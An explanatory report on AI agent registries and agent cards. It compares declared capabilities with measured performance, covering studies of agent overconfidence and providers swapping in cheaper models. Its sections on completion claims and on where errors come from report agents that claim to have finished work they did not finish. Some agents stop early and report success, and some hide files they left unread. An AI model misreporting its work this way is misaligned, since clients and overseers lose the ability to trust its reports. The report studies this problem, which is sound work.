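# Declared Capabilities and Observed Performance in AI Agent Registries

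## What agents declare when they register

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that accepts a task in ordinary language and works through it in steps of its own, calling other software along the way. Firms and individual developers offer such agents as services. An agent registry is a searchable list that records each agent's identity, how to reach it and what it can do, in the words of the agent or its developer. The client is the person, ordinary program or other agent that picks an agent from the list and gives it a task.

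An agent registry is more like a trade directory than a licensing board. The developer writes the agent's entry, and in the best-known designs the registry operator checks, at most, who wrote it. Clients often find out whether an agent can do the work only after choosing it.

### One task, from search to outcome

Suppose a law firm's software needs a Portuguese lease translated into English, and the available agents use Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for communication between agents. Google released A2A in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026, according to specification.website's *a2a agent cards*.

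A2A does not specify how a client finds candidate agents. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, explain that the agents' addresses may come from a registry, a standard location on a provider's website or a manually configured list. The firm's software then downloads each candidate's agent card, a structured file in which the agent describes its skills, its address and how to call it. The software passes the card's text to its own language model, which chooses an agent. The choice is based on what the agents declare, before the client has seen any translation.

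A better search service would help only somewhat. Agentic Resource Discovery's *ARD Specification*, an August 2026 proposal with authors from Google and Hugging Face, would move the search from the client's language model to a dedicated index. The *ARD Specification* says that agent descriptions "tend to be generic" and proposes that the index also use other signals, such as sample queries, the publisher's identity and usage patterns. Of these, only usage patterns are based on what clients did, and they measure popularity rather than success.

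The client now sends the lease. Under A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the remote agent normally opens a task with its own identifier, and the task ends in one of four states: completed, failed, canceled or rejected. The output, here the English document, comes back as an artifact. This is the first evidence in the sequence of how the agent performs, but "completed" is weaker evidence than it sounds because the remote agent sets that state itself. It can mark a task "completed" even when the translation wrongly assigns the landlord's repair duties to the tenant. Someone on the client's side has to read the artifact and decide whether it is acceptable. None of A2A's core operations lets the client post that judgment, so any record of outcomes for the next client has to be kept outside the protocol, in a registry or marketplace that collects it.

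### The agent card

A card for the imaginary lease translator might look like this, with the signature cut short:

```json
{
  "name": "Lease Translator",
  "description": "Translates property contracts. 98% accuracy.",
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "https://lease-translator.example/a2a",
    "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true },
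  "defaultInputModes": ["application/pdf"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/pdf"],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "pt-en-lease",
    "name": "Portuguese to English leases",
    "description": "Produces translations ready for signature.",
    "tags": ["translation", "legal", "portuguese"]
  }],
  "signatures": [{
    "protected": "eyJhbGciOi...",
    "signature": "kP3v9xTm..."
  }]
}
```

Version 1.0 of the protocol defines fourteen fields and requires eight of them. The example has the required eight plus a signature. The other optional fields cover the provider's name, links to documentation and an icon, and the login methods the agent accepts.

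| Field | What the developer enters | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| `name`, `description` | Free text | That the text is there |
| `version` | The developer's own version number | Whether it differs from the last download |
| `supportedInterfaces` | Address, message format, protocol version | Whether a server answers there in that format |
| `capabilities` | Protocol features | Whether each feature works on request |
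| `defaultInputModes`, `defaultOutputModes` | File types | Whether the agent accepts and returns them |
| `skills` | Name, description and tags for each ability | That the required parts are there |
| `signatures` | Cryptographic signatures | Whether the text matches what the key holder signed |

The `capabilities` field lists protocol features such as streaming (sending output piece by piece), not skills such as translation. If a client tries to stream from an agent whose card does not list streaming, the specification requires the agent to return an error.

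The ability to translate belongs under `skills`. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for version 1, describes skills as behaviors that the agent is "likely to succeed at". The format has no field for how likely success is, how many trials support the claim, or who ran them. A developer could add such fields through A2A's extension mechanism, but only clients that support the extension could use them. A registry can therefore confirm that a card is well formed, that its address works and that its signature is valid, but these checks don't show whether the agent can translate a lease. To check that, someone has to send the agent work and grade the result.

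### Text, labels and numbers

A card describes an agent's skills mostly in free text. Free text can include qualifications that no fixed field would hold, such as "residential leases only", and a language model can pick them up, but it also lets developers write whatever is persuasive.

Skill labels are less detailed than written descriptions, but they let a client filter and compare agents. The tags in an A2A card are simply keywords, while other systems use a shared vocabulary. According to *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025), the AGNTCY Agent Directory Service indexes agents by a hierarchy of skills and domains. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for agent infrastructure, recommends keeping both the labels, for filtering, and the original wording, for explanation and review. It also warns that a search match cannot prove that an agent has the declared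 ability. A single label can also cover very different tasks. "Legal translation" includes both a one-page notice to quit and a ninety-page shipping contract, and an agent may handle one well and the other badly.

Some numerical self-scores may be real measurements. But the "98% accuracy" on the imaginary card comes with no test set or number of attempts, and it is unclear whether the percentage refers to words, clauses, whole documents or something else. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues classify unsupported performance figures, such as "94.7% accuracy", as ranking manipulation because they can influence which agent a model chooses without changing the agent. This seems a little harsh on a developer who did run a test and had nowhere else to report it. Still, a client who has only the card cannot tell that developer from one who made the number up.

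### Three quantities to keep apart

Declared capability is what an agent or its developer says the agent can do, whether as text, a skill label or a numerical score. Observed performance is the record of the agent's results on tasks or tests. The client needs to know a third thing, the probability of success, which is the chance that a given agent will complete a given kind of task to the client's standard.

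We write this probability as p(a, k) for agent a and task kind k. If the record shows s successes in n attempts at tasks of kind k, then s/n is an estimate of p(a, k). Its reliability depends on how closely the past tasks resemble the new one, whether the agent has changed since then (a developer can swap the underlying model overnight), and whether the record is truthful.

If clients accepted 45 of the lease translator's last 50 documents, its estimated success rate would be 90%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. An agent with the declared 98% success rate would have only about a 0.3% chance of failing five or more times in 50, so the declaration would be hard to believe. Four acceptances out of five would be much weaker evidence against it, because an agent that succeeds 98% of the time still has nearly a 10% chance of failing at least once in five attempts.

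An agent's probability of success depends on the client's standard as well as on the agent. A firm that only wants the gist of a lease will accept translations that a firm about to sign it would reject, so a single probability on the agent's card cannot be accurate for both.

### What a signature establishes

To sign a card, a provider uses a private key to compute a short code from the card's contents. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key's holder signed the card and that nobody has altered it since. This is a good defense against an impostor who posts a card in a well-known firm's name, but it doesn't show whether the translations are any good. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues make the same point about A2A, noting that a genuine provider can correctly sign a card full of deceptive claims.

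Some newer designs attach signatures to individual claims. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol, backs every advertised capability with a verifiable credential, a signed statement that a client can trace to its issuer. AgentFacts, the metadata format of the NANDA Index project, separates what an agent asserts about itself from what third parties attest, so a client can give self-assertions less weight. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) contrasts this separation with A2A's self-declared cards. But a third party's attestation is only as reliable as the evaluation behind it. An issuer that graded the agent on two hundred leases can produce a credential identical in form to one from an issuer that only skimmed the agent's marketing material.

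*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) describes "trust cards", which add certificate fingerprints, references to a public log, the agent's lifecycle status and a trust level to the usual description. The search service removes expired, revoked or untrusted agents before it returns results. An agent that translates poorly but has a current certificate stays in the results unless someone has lowered its trust level because of its poor translations.

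### Who writes the entry and who checks it

In a company registry, the organization that uses the agents also controls the list. Singh and colleagues' example is Microsoft Entra Agent ID, a managed directory that applies the organization's policies on access and agent life cycles. Its checks cover what an agent is permitted to do more than how well it does it, though a client inside the company can usually find the team that built the agent and ask about its abilities.

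Open directories accept entries from outsiders. One is the MCP Registry, which lists servers for the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools. A publisher must log in through GitHub and, for a name that belongs to a web domain, prove control of that domain. The registry stores only descriptions of the servers, not their code. An A2A card on a provider's own website doesn't go through even this check, because the provider both writes and hosts it. Such cards were still rare in 2026. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected 310 cards.

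Anyone who pays the transaction fee can add an entry to a blockchain registry. A program on the blockchain enforces the format rules, and no administrator can refuse or revoke an entry.

### ERC-8004

The main example is ERC-8004, a standard for Ethereum, which is a public blockchain that can run programs. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) drafted it in August 2025. It went live on Ethereum's main network on January 29, 2026, although *AgentValve* (2026) still called it a proposed standard in October. It divides the record among an Identity Registry, a Reputation Registry and a Validation Registry.

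The Identity Registry issues each agent a numbered token. The token points to a registration file, normally stored off the blockchain, with the agent's name, a description and a list of services, which may include an A2A card. So someone who looks up an agent on the blockchain often ends up reading the developer's own account of it. The owner can sell the token, and because feedback is attached to the token's number, the buyer also gets the feedback left under the previous owner.

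An owner can also register first and supply the file later, or never. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 170,000 registrations across three blockchains by May 13, 2026. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file with at least one service endpoint. The dashboard ASPERN showed 941,317 registrations in October, and 22% had a readable card, which is probably a looser test. By either measure, most registrations include no declaration that a client could use.

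Clients write feedback to the Reputation Registry. Each record holds a positive or negative number and up to two free-form tags that name what the number measures, such as "uptime" or "successRate". The contract rejects feedback from the agent's owner and operators. A client may revoke a record, which flags it without deleting it, and anyone may append a reply. A linked file can identify the task and skill and include proof of payment, but all of that is optional. An earlier revision of the standard on Ethereum's site limited scores to a range of 0 to 100 and required the agent to authorize each client in advance. The deployed contracts accept numbers on any scale, so a 5 from one client and a 95 from another may represent the same opinion.

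That earlier revision acknowledged that the design can cryptographically tie a registration file to an agent but "cannot cryptographically guarantee that advertised capabilities are functional and non-malicious". It relied for that on reputation and the Validation Registry, where an agent's owner or operator asks a named validator to check a piece of work and only that validator can answer. The validator might rerun the job with its own money at stake, or verify a cryptographic proof or a hardware attestation of how the agent computed the output. Such a proof or attestation shows that a particular program ran as promised, but the program may still translate badly.

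Clients probably could not use the Validation Registry in the first months. Xiong and colleagues, who collected the registries' records directly from the blockchains, found no confirmed main-network deployment of it by mid-May 2026. Quicknode's *The three ERC-8004 registries*, a vendor's explainer from April 2026, says all three contracts are deployed together on every supported chain, but Xiong and colleagues' account is more credible. Until that registry is deployed, client feedback is the only evidence of performance that ERC-8004 itself supplies, and Xiong and colleagues found that feedback cheap to fake.

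## Why agents overestimate their own chance of success

Suppose the lease translator's developer is honest but has no test results, and so fills in the card with the agent's own estimate of how likely it is to translate a lease to a law firm's standard. That estimate will probably be too high. Since late 2025, several research groups have asked language-model agents to predict their own success and compared the predictions with the results. Nearly all of the groups found overconfidence. The agents in these experiments had no client to win over, so this problem is different from a seller's deliberate overstatement.

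### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's stated probabilities of success can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match how often the agent succeeds. A well-calibrated agent succeeds at about seven in ten of the tasks it gives a 70% chance. Discrimination is how well the probabilities separate tasks that will succeed from tasks that will fail.

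Suppose two agents each translate ten leases and get five right. Agent A estimates a 50% chance of success for every lease. Its calibration is perfect, but it has no discrimination, because it gives the same estimate for the leases it will get right and the ones it will get wrong. Agent B estimates 95% for each of the five leases it will get right and 90% for each of the five it will get wrong. Its average estimate is 92.5% against a true rate of 50%, so its calibration is terrible, but its discrimination is perfect. A client who has noticed this pattern can send B only the leases it rates at 95% and never receive a bad translation.

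Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error. They sort the estimates into bands, take the gap between the average estimate and the success rate in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more estimates. Agent A scores 0. Agent B, whose estimates all fall in the top band, scores 42.5 percentage points. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Agent A scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss, and agent B scores 1.

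Poor calibration is the easier of the two faults for a client to correct. With enough past results, a client can learn to read B's "90%" as "will fail", but relabeling can't help with A because its numbers are all the same.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) collected estimates of the chance of success at three stages of a task. It used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects in which tests check whether each change works. The average task needed 107 lines of changes across about four files. The models were GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from around the end of 2025.

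The estimates came from a second agent built on the same model as the one doing the work, so they are not quite self-assessments. Before the work, the second agent saw the task and could read the code but not run it. During the work, it read the record of progress at the quarter, half and three-quarter marks. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change.

| Model | Tasks solved | Predicted before | Predicted after | Predicted after a search for bugs |
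|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | about 70% | 73% | about 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | about 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | about 64% | 61% | about 47% |

With 100 tasks, the standard error on each success rate is under 5 points, so chance can't explain gaps of 34 points or more. Most of the errors were overestimates. Of the predictions on tasks that failed, 62% put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of predictions on tasks that succeeded put it below 30%.

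It is much less certain whether the estimates distinguished tasks the agents would solve from tasks they would fail. For estimates made before the work, AUROC was 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 for Opus 4.5 and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. For estimates made after it, the figures were 0.58, 0.55 and 0.51. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, partly because Gemini 3 Pro solved only 22 tasks and the other two models not many more. The interval for GPT-5.2-Codex before the work runs from 0.50 to 0.75, and the one for Opus 4.5 after the work runs from 0.42 to 0.67, so both include 0.50, the value expected from random guessing.

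All three models estimated the chance of success slightly better before the work than after it, although they had less information. No single difference is statistically significant, but Kaddour and colleagues plausibly suggest that a tidy-looking solution reassures the reviewer. In one case, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The agent that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success, because success depended on knowing an exact setting name. The agent that saw the finished change estimated 82%, but the change failed.

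Estimates made during the work were no more useful. Confidence fell over the course of 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's tasks and 97% of Opus 4.5's, but it fell about as much on tasks that went on to succeed as on those that failed. Three-quarters of the way through, Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success was 17%, ten points below its actual success rate, so the paper's claim that all its results show overconfidence is slightly too strong.

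Telling the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the change was correct, lowered the estimates by 12 to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the drop was about as large on good changes as on bad ones, and a simple statistical correction of the original estimates would have calibrated them much better. For the other two models, the estimates fell further on bad changes, as they would if the models' judgment had improved, though these differences could be chance. The bug search cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23, and it still left every model overconfident by at least 20 points.

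A second opinion from a different model would not have helped much. Before starting work, all three models agreed on whether a task would pass or fail in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. In a small side test, both GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini rated GPT-5.2-Codex's changes above Gemini's, so favoritism toward their own work does not explain the results.

### The contract experiment

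Overconfidence matters more when an agent has to act on its estimate. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave models the role of a software contractor. The model received nine offers in a row, each for a short Python task. For each one, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct solution earned one dollar, an incorrect one cost a dollar, and declining cost nothing. The model could see earlier offers, decisions and results and learn from them.

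The tasks came from two pools: 271 that every model in the original test group could solve, and 193 that none of them could. Each of the nine offers could come from either pool, giving 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences. Barkan and colleagues ran one trial of each. A model that accepted every offer, or declined every offer, would break even on average. A model with perfect foresight would, on average, accept half the offers and earn $4.50 per trial.

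The instructions strongly encouraged caution, describing some contracts as very challenging and past failures as a sign of overconfidence. Yet every model's average prediction was still above 50% at the ninth offer.

The models responded to failure very differently. GPT-4.1 barely changed its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also made large gains, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model despite being more capable.

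The profit rose mainly because these models accepted fewer contracts. They were hardly any better at telling good contracts from bad ones. Let h be the share of solvable contracts that a model accepts and f the share of unsolvable ones. Half of the offers are of each kind, so:

expected profit per offer = ½h − ½f

A model that accepts every contract has h = f = 1 and earns nothing. Suppose it becomes more selective and accepts 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the unsolvable ones (the numbers are invented, but the logic is general). It now earns 20 cents per offer, though its ranking of the contracts may not have changed. The model already had this discrimination but made no use of it when accepting every contract. A model with no discrimination would gain nothing from being more selective, because h and f would fall together.

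This fits what Barkan and colleagues measured. In the models that became profitable, AUROC rose only slightly and stated probabilities fell modestly. But the models were averse to risk, so a small drop in confidence led them to turn down many more offers. Each model chose fairly rationally given its own estimates, but those estimates were inaccurate, and an agent that earns money only when it succeeds would lose money by relying on them.

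Every task was one that either all of the original models could solve or none could, so a model could do well just by recognizing which tasks are hard for language models in general, without knowing anything about itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives some reason to think that models have little self-knowledge. On four text-based evaluations, one of them of capability, leading models did not describe themselves detectably more accurately than small models did, and their predictions fit the small models' behavior about as well as their own.

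Barkan and colleagues also followed agents through 499 longer software tasks. The Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked, whereas in Kaddour and colleagues' study the estimated chance of success for Opus 4.5 fell. This may be because the working agent gave the estimate in one study and an onlooker gave it in the other. In both studies, though, the Claude models' estimates separated success from failure less well late in the work than at the start.

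### Results on later models

The models in these two studies have newer successors, and it would be useful to repeat the contract experiment on them. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) reports a similar test of 2026 models, which had to predict their success on command-line tasks from the task description alone. All were overconfident. On the easier of two benchmarks, predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 points for GLM-5.2 and, for two small models, by 22 points (Tmax-9B) and 38 points (Qwen3.5-9B). On the harder benchmark, the models lowered their predictions, but their success rates fell further, so the gaps grew by two or three points.

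In the newest study, *EmbodiedMonitor* (November 2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated household tasks each, from waving a hand to finding bread, eating it and lying down. The simulator sometimes interfered without warning, for instance by making the agent drop what it was holding. Before starting, each model listed the task requirements it expected to meet and gave a probability that the list was exactly right. This probability measures confidence in the forecast rather than in success, but the two are close in practice because the models mostly forecast near-complete success.

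Discrimination was fairly good, with AUROC between 0.72 and 0.87 before the work, but calibration was mostly poor, with errors from 14 to 55 points. As with agents A and B, good discrimination did not always come with good calibration. GPT-6 Luna had the best discrimination of the eight models but a calibration error of 35 points, while GPT-6.1 Terra had the smallest calibration error and the second-worst discrimination. Yang and colleagues then fitted a simple correction curve for each model on some of the tasks and tested it on the rest, where the errors fell to between 7 and 13 points.

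The higher AUROC figures may reflect progress since Kaddour and colleagues' study, but telling a hand wave from a three-part chore is much easier than ranking a hundred difficult coding tasks. The eight models include Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 but not the larger Opus 5.5, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest agents that a registry might list.

### What "completed" is worth

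When they finish, most agents report that the task is done without stating a probability that they succeeded. An A2A agent, for example, marks its own task "completed". *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) checked such claims for two agents on the same 361 desktop-computer tasks. One was a system built on the 2026 model qwen3.7-plus, and the other was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model from 2025.

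| | qwen3.7-plus system | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 290 (80.3%) | 113 (31.3%) |
| Claims of completion | 331 | 214 |
| Claims that were correct | 80.7% | 44.9% |
| Reports of failure | 0 | 142 |

The stronger agent's claims to have finished a task were right far more often, but only because it solved far more tasks. Its overall success rate was 80.3%, and its chance of success when it claimed to have finished was 80.7%, so a client who knew the overall rate would learn almost nothing from the claim. The weaker agent's claims were less reliable but more informative, because they raised the chance of success from 31.3% to 44.9%. The stronger agent never reported a failure once it had begun work, although a separate screening stage refused 20 tasks as impossible. The comparison covers only two systems, with different makers and designs, so it doesn't show that agents in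 general stop admitting failure as they improve.

Other 2026 studies found the same kind of false report. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents asked to review a set of files left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended with a misleading report that either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, tested nine leading models, including Opus 5.5, on long chains of programming work. Failing agents often stopped early and reported success, having checked their work only against their own expectations.

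### Where the error comes from

Agents probably overestimate their chance of success in large part because an agent that misreads a task will usually misread it again when it checks the result. If an agent translating a lease takes the Portuguese word for "landlord" to mean "tenant", proofreading won't help, because the English will match what it thinks the Portuguese says.

Coding agents are a clear example because they write and run their own tests. Passing these tests gives an agent a reason to be confident, but it gives the client only weak evidence that the work is correct. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents ran tests on 97% of requests. Work that had just passed a local test run failed hidden checks 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all work. *FeatureArc* (2026) found a somewhat larger but still small difference. Agents passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the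 time when their own final tests had passed, and 47.9% when they had not.

Overestimation gets worse on long tasks. If each of twenty steps has a 95% chance of success, and the steps are independent, the whole task has only a 36% chance. An agent that judges each step likely to succeed can easily overestimate its chance of completing them all.

Training may also contribute. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey, lists several suggested causes of overconfidence, including task length, training data that contains few failures or expressions of doubt, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The survey also reports that larger models often, but not consistently, judge themselves more accurately, and that models were underconfident on one coaching task.

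Training can reduce this error, whatever its cause. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a text-based household game and rewarded it for stating a confidence that matched how the attempt turned out. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent did no worse at the game. It mostly learned to recognize, from the first step, which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. The training used 2,880 graded attempts for one model in one game, so a developer who wanted the same improvement on leases would need many graded leases.

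### From single tasks to a registered skill

In most of these experiments, researchers asked models about one task at a time, such as a particular bug, contract or chore. A registered skill such as "Portuguese to English leases", however, covers every lease a client might send, and often a developer wrote the entry without asking the model anything.

The upward bias should persist when an agent estimates its success rate over many tasks. The 73% that GPT-5.2-Codex predicted is already an average over 100 tasks, and averaging did not cancel the errors because most of them were overestimates. So an agent that set its declared success rate by averaging its guesses about sample tasks would publish a number about as inflated as the guesses. A model might answer differently if asked directly for its success rate on all leases, which these experiments did not do.

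A single score for a skill mostly loses discrimination, because it can't vary from task to task. GPT-6 Luna's ability to spot the tasks it will fail is useful to a client only if the client can show it the task and get an estimate before hiring it. Some company systems work roughly like this, with agents bidding for each job, so the single-task results apply to them directly. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a framework for finding failures in such systems, includes calibrated confidence among the requirements for assigning work by capability claims and bids.

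Clients who use self-estimates to compare agents could do worse than clients who ignore the estimates. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Pro gave the highest estimates both before and after the work and solved the fewest tasks. Three models are too few to show that weaker agents overestimate their success more, though the small models in *Blind Spots* fit the pattern. Subtracting the same amount from every estimate would not solve this, because an amount that corrects GLM-5.2's estimate would leave Qwen3.5-9B's 25 points too high.

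A declared success rate for a whole skill can also mislead when the agent isn't overconfident. Suppose the translator succeeds on 95% of short notices and 40% of long contracts, and the developer's test set was 80% notices. The developer would accurately declare a rate of 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%, but a client whose work is 80% long contracts would see 51%. *CADMAS-CTX* (2026) makes the same point about coding agents, which may do well on short edits and badly on long debugging.

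It is unclear how far these results apply to a developer's own claims, because the experiments measured models. A developer may have logs, complaints and test results that the model has never seen, and could be much better calibrated. But a developer may also have asked a model to write the card and changed nothing. The experiments are evidence about a card only to the extent that a model supplied its claims. Most of them also used tasks that a program can grade. Kaddour and colleagues warn that overconfidence may look different where success is a matter of judgment, such as when a lawyer decides whether a translated lease is fit to sign.

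## Why written descriptions predict results poorly

Even an honest developer with good test results can publish a description that gives a client little basis for predicting how the agent will perform on the next task. A few lines of text leave out much of what determines whether an agent succeeds, and the text stays the same when the agent changes.

### What the text leaves out

Skill labels such as "legal translation" are often too coarse for the task, and many real cards are even vaguer. *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work* (Lane, 2026) reports that most of the companies reviewed so far publish a card with one generic skill, served by the platform that hosts their documentation. A client can't use cards like these to choose between two companies.

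*SkillRouter* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse search systems perform when they see only a skill's name and short description. A skill here is a set of packaged instructions that a coding agent loads when needed, with a name, a description and a full text. For each of 75 tasks, the systems had to find a suitable skill among about 80,000. The strongest ready-made system ranked a needed skill first 68% of the time with the full texts, but only 24% of the time with just names and descriptions. After a language model rewrote the correct skills' descriptions from their full texts, the second figure rose to 61%. Better descriptions would therefore recover much of the loss, though probably less than this result suggests, because only the correct skills got new descriptions, which may have made them stand out. A client choosing a remote agent usually can't read the agent's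 internal instructions.

An agent's results also depend on its tools and on the input. Two agents that translate leases could publish identical, accurate cards and both accept PDF files, though only one has a tool for reading scanned pages. Only that agent can translate a photographed lease, although both can translate a typed one.

Descriptions can leave out abilities too. *AgentSearchBench* (Wu, Mammadli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Java Code Guide, an agent from OpenAI's GPT Store. It runs on GPT-5.2 and has a web browser, an image generator and Python, but its short description covers only Java coding standards and quality. It could probably translate a simple lease, but no client looking for a translator would find it.

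### Changes after registration

The developer can replace an agent's model, prompt or tools without updating its card. Suppose the lease translator's developer measured a 90% success rate, published it on the card, and then moved to a cheaper model. The card would still list 90%. The figure can also become outdated without the developer's knowledge, for instance when someone edits a legal dictionary that the agent consults. Clients can learn of a change from the card's `version` field only if the developer updates it.

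A registry can keep its copy of an agent's description current. APIs.io, a catalog of companies' software interfaces (APIs), opened an agent registry in September 2026. According to *One Missing Field Keeps 53 Agent Cards Out of the Registry* (2026), it downloads every registered card again each night and declares a registration dead after three failures in a row. This process can detect that a card has been edited or is missing, but not that the agent is running a new model if its card hasn't changed.

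### Services that run a different model

Sometimes the declared model does only some of the work, or none of it. *KBF* (2026) notes that flagship models cost much more than budget ones and that users cannot directly check which model answers them, which creates a motive to substitute a cheaper model. A developer who buys model access through a reseller may be a victim of this substitution and name the wrong model on the agent's card in good faith.

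One audit, which *AgentProv* (2026) cites, flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama, Meta's family of open models, because the pattern of their answers differed from what the auditors expected. This doesn't prove that the 11 providers were cheating. *API-TAIL* (2026) explains that honest providers choose their own randomness settings, default instructions and serving software, usually without documenting them. *AgentProv* found that such default instructions can cause a text-based test to wrongly flag an honest provider.

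Newer tests try to tell substitution from ordinary variation. *KBF* uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. The auditor looks for questions that the official service answers consistently, rightly or wrongly, and prefers those that a cheaper model answers differently. The auditor then puts these questions to the suspect service. In a trial on 16 services, this method caught all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. *AgentProv* instead offers the model a choice of tools and compares which ones it calls. It detected the difference in all 630 pairs of models tested. These results show that auditors can detect a complete swap, but not how common swaps are.

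Smaller changes are harder to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared services running the same model at different numerical precisions (lower precision is cheaper). With eight responses, the AUROC for telling two services apart was 1.00 for Qwen3-235B but only 0.67 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

A provider can also send just a share ρ of requests to a cheaper model. If the declared model succeeds with probability p₁ and the cheaper one with probability p₂, the client's chance of success is

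p = (1 − ρ)p₁ + ρp₂

If the better model succeeds on 90% of requests (p₁), the cheaper model succeeds on 60% (p₂), and 5% of requests go to the cheaper model (ρ), the client gets a success rate of 88.5%. Few clients would notice the loss. An auditor who sends 20 prompts has a 36% chance of never reaching the cheaper model.

### Cards that clients cannot read

Card formats also go out of date. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts A2A, version 1.0 replaced the card's single address with a list of interfaces, each with its own address and protocol version. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum, warns that a client built for version 0.3 will immediately fail to read a 1.0 card.

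APIs.io has surveyed how many published agent cards meet the A2A format. *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) describes the first round, in which APIs.io checked all 22,341 web hosts named in its catalog for a card at A2A's current and former standard locations. The latest full breakdown comes from *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, as it stood on September 21.

| Date in 2026 | Providers or cards found | Passed | Failed a required check |
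|---|---|---|---|
| July 29 | 65 | 10 (15%) | 41 |
| September 16 | 226 | 160 (71%) | 56 |
| September 21 | 421 | 258 (61%) | 124 |

The remaining cards had only minor faults. In *X Has A Docs Platform Agent Card. What Reddit And Meta Publish*, Lane (2026) put the number of conformant cards at 934 by mid-November.

Improvement by developers explains at most part of the jump between July and September. In September, APIs.io replaced hand-assigned grades with computed ones and found that 52 of its 226 grades had been wrong, 46 of them too harsh. The sample also grew. Its companies come from an API catalog and may not be typical of agent developers.

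The computed grade depends on three required checks: `capabilities` must be an object, `skills` must be a list, and the card must give a `protocolVersion`. Of the 56 cards that failed in mid-September, 53 lacked the version number. But version 1.0 moved that number into the list of interfaces, and the survey page still lists the use of `supportedInterfaces`, which 1.0 requires, as an error. Some of the failed cards may therefore be correct under the current standard, possibly including the lease translator's card, which follows it, so the 61% is best treated as a rough figure.

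A card included in the catalog's count can also fail in use. *The A2A CLI turns any script into an agent* (2026) reports that in October, APIs.io tested its own card with the A2A project's new official client. The client rejected the card because one entry combined two login methods where version 1.0 allows only one.

### Testing descriptions against results

AgentSearchBench, which Wu and colleagues at University College London released in April 2026, measures how well text predicts an agent's performance. It contains 9,759 agents from the GPT Store, Google Cloud Marketplace and the AgentAI Platform. The researchers could run 7,867 of them through an interface.

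GPT-5.2 wrote the tasks from the agents' documentation. Of the tasks, 2,952 are executable queries, which an agent can attempt as written, and 500 of those queries combine several subtasks. Another 259 tasks are high-level descriptions, such as "Monitor, summarize, and compare news and web sources". For each query, the researchers combined three text-search methods to pick 20 candidate agents, then ran them. The benchmark took 66,740 runs in total.

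A language model graded each response from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as success. Wu and colleagues dropped queries that all or none of the candidates solved. A high-level description can't be run directly, so they linked each one to about ten queries and scored an agent by the share it solved. Agents earned less credit for succeeding at tasks outside their documentation.

In the main ranking test, each method received the 20 agents with the best results on a task and had to put them in order from their text. The measure was NDCG@5, which adds up the scores of the first five agents, giving less weight to lower places, and divides the total by what the best possible order would have earned. In the usual form, the agent in place i has score rᵢ and the total is

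DCG@5 = Σ rᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for i = 1 to 5

A perfect order scores 100 on NDCG, but a wrong order can also score high. If one agent solves eight tasks in ten and another solves four, listing them in the wrong order still scores 86, even though a client who hires the first agent listed is then half as likely to succeed. The same order would score 50 on NDCG@1, which counts only the first place.

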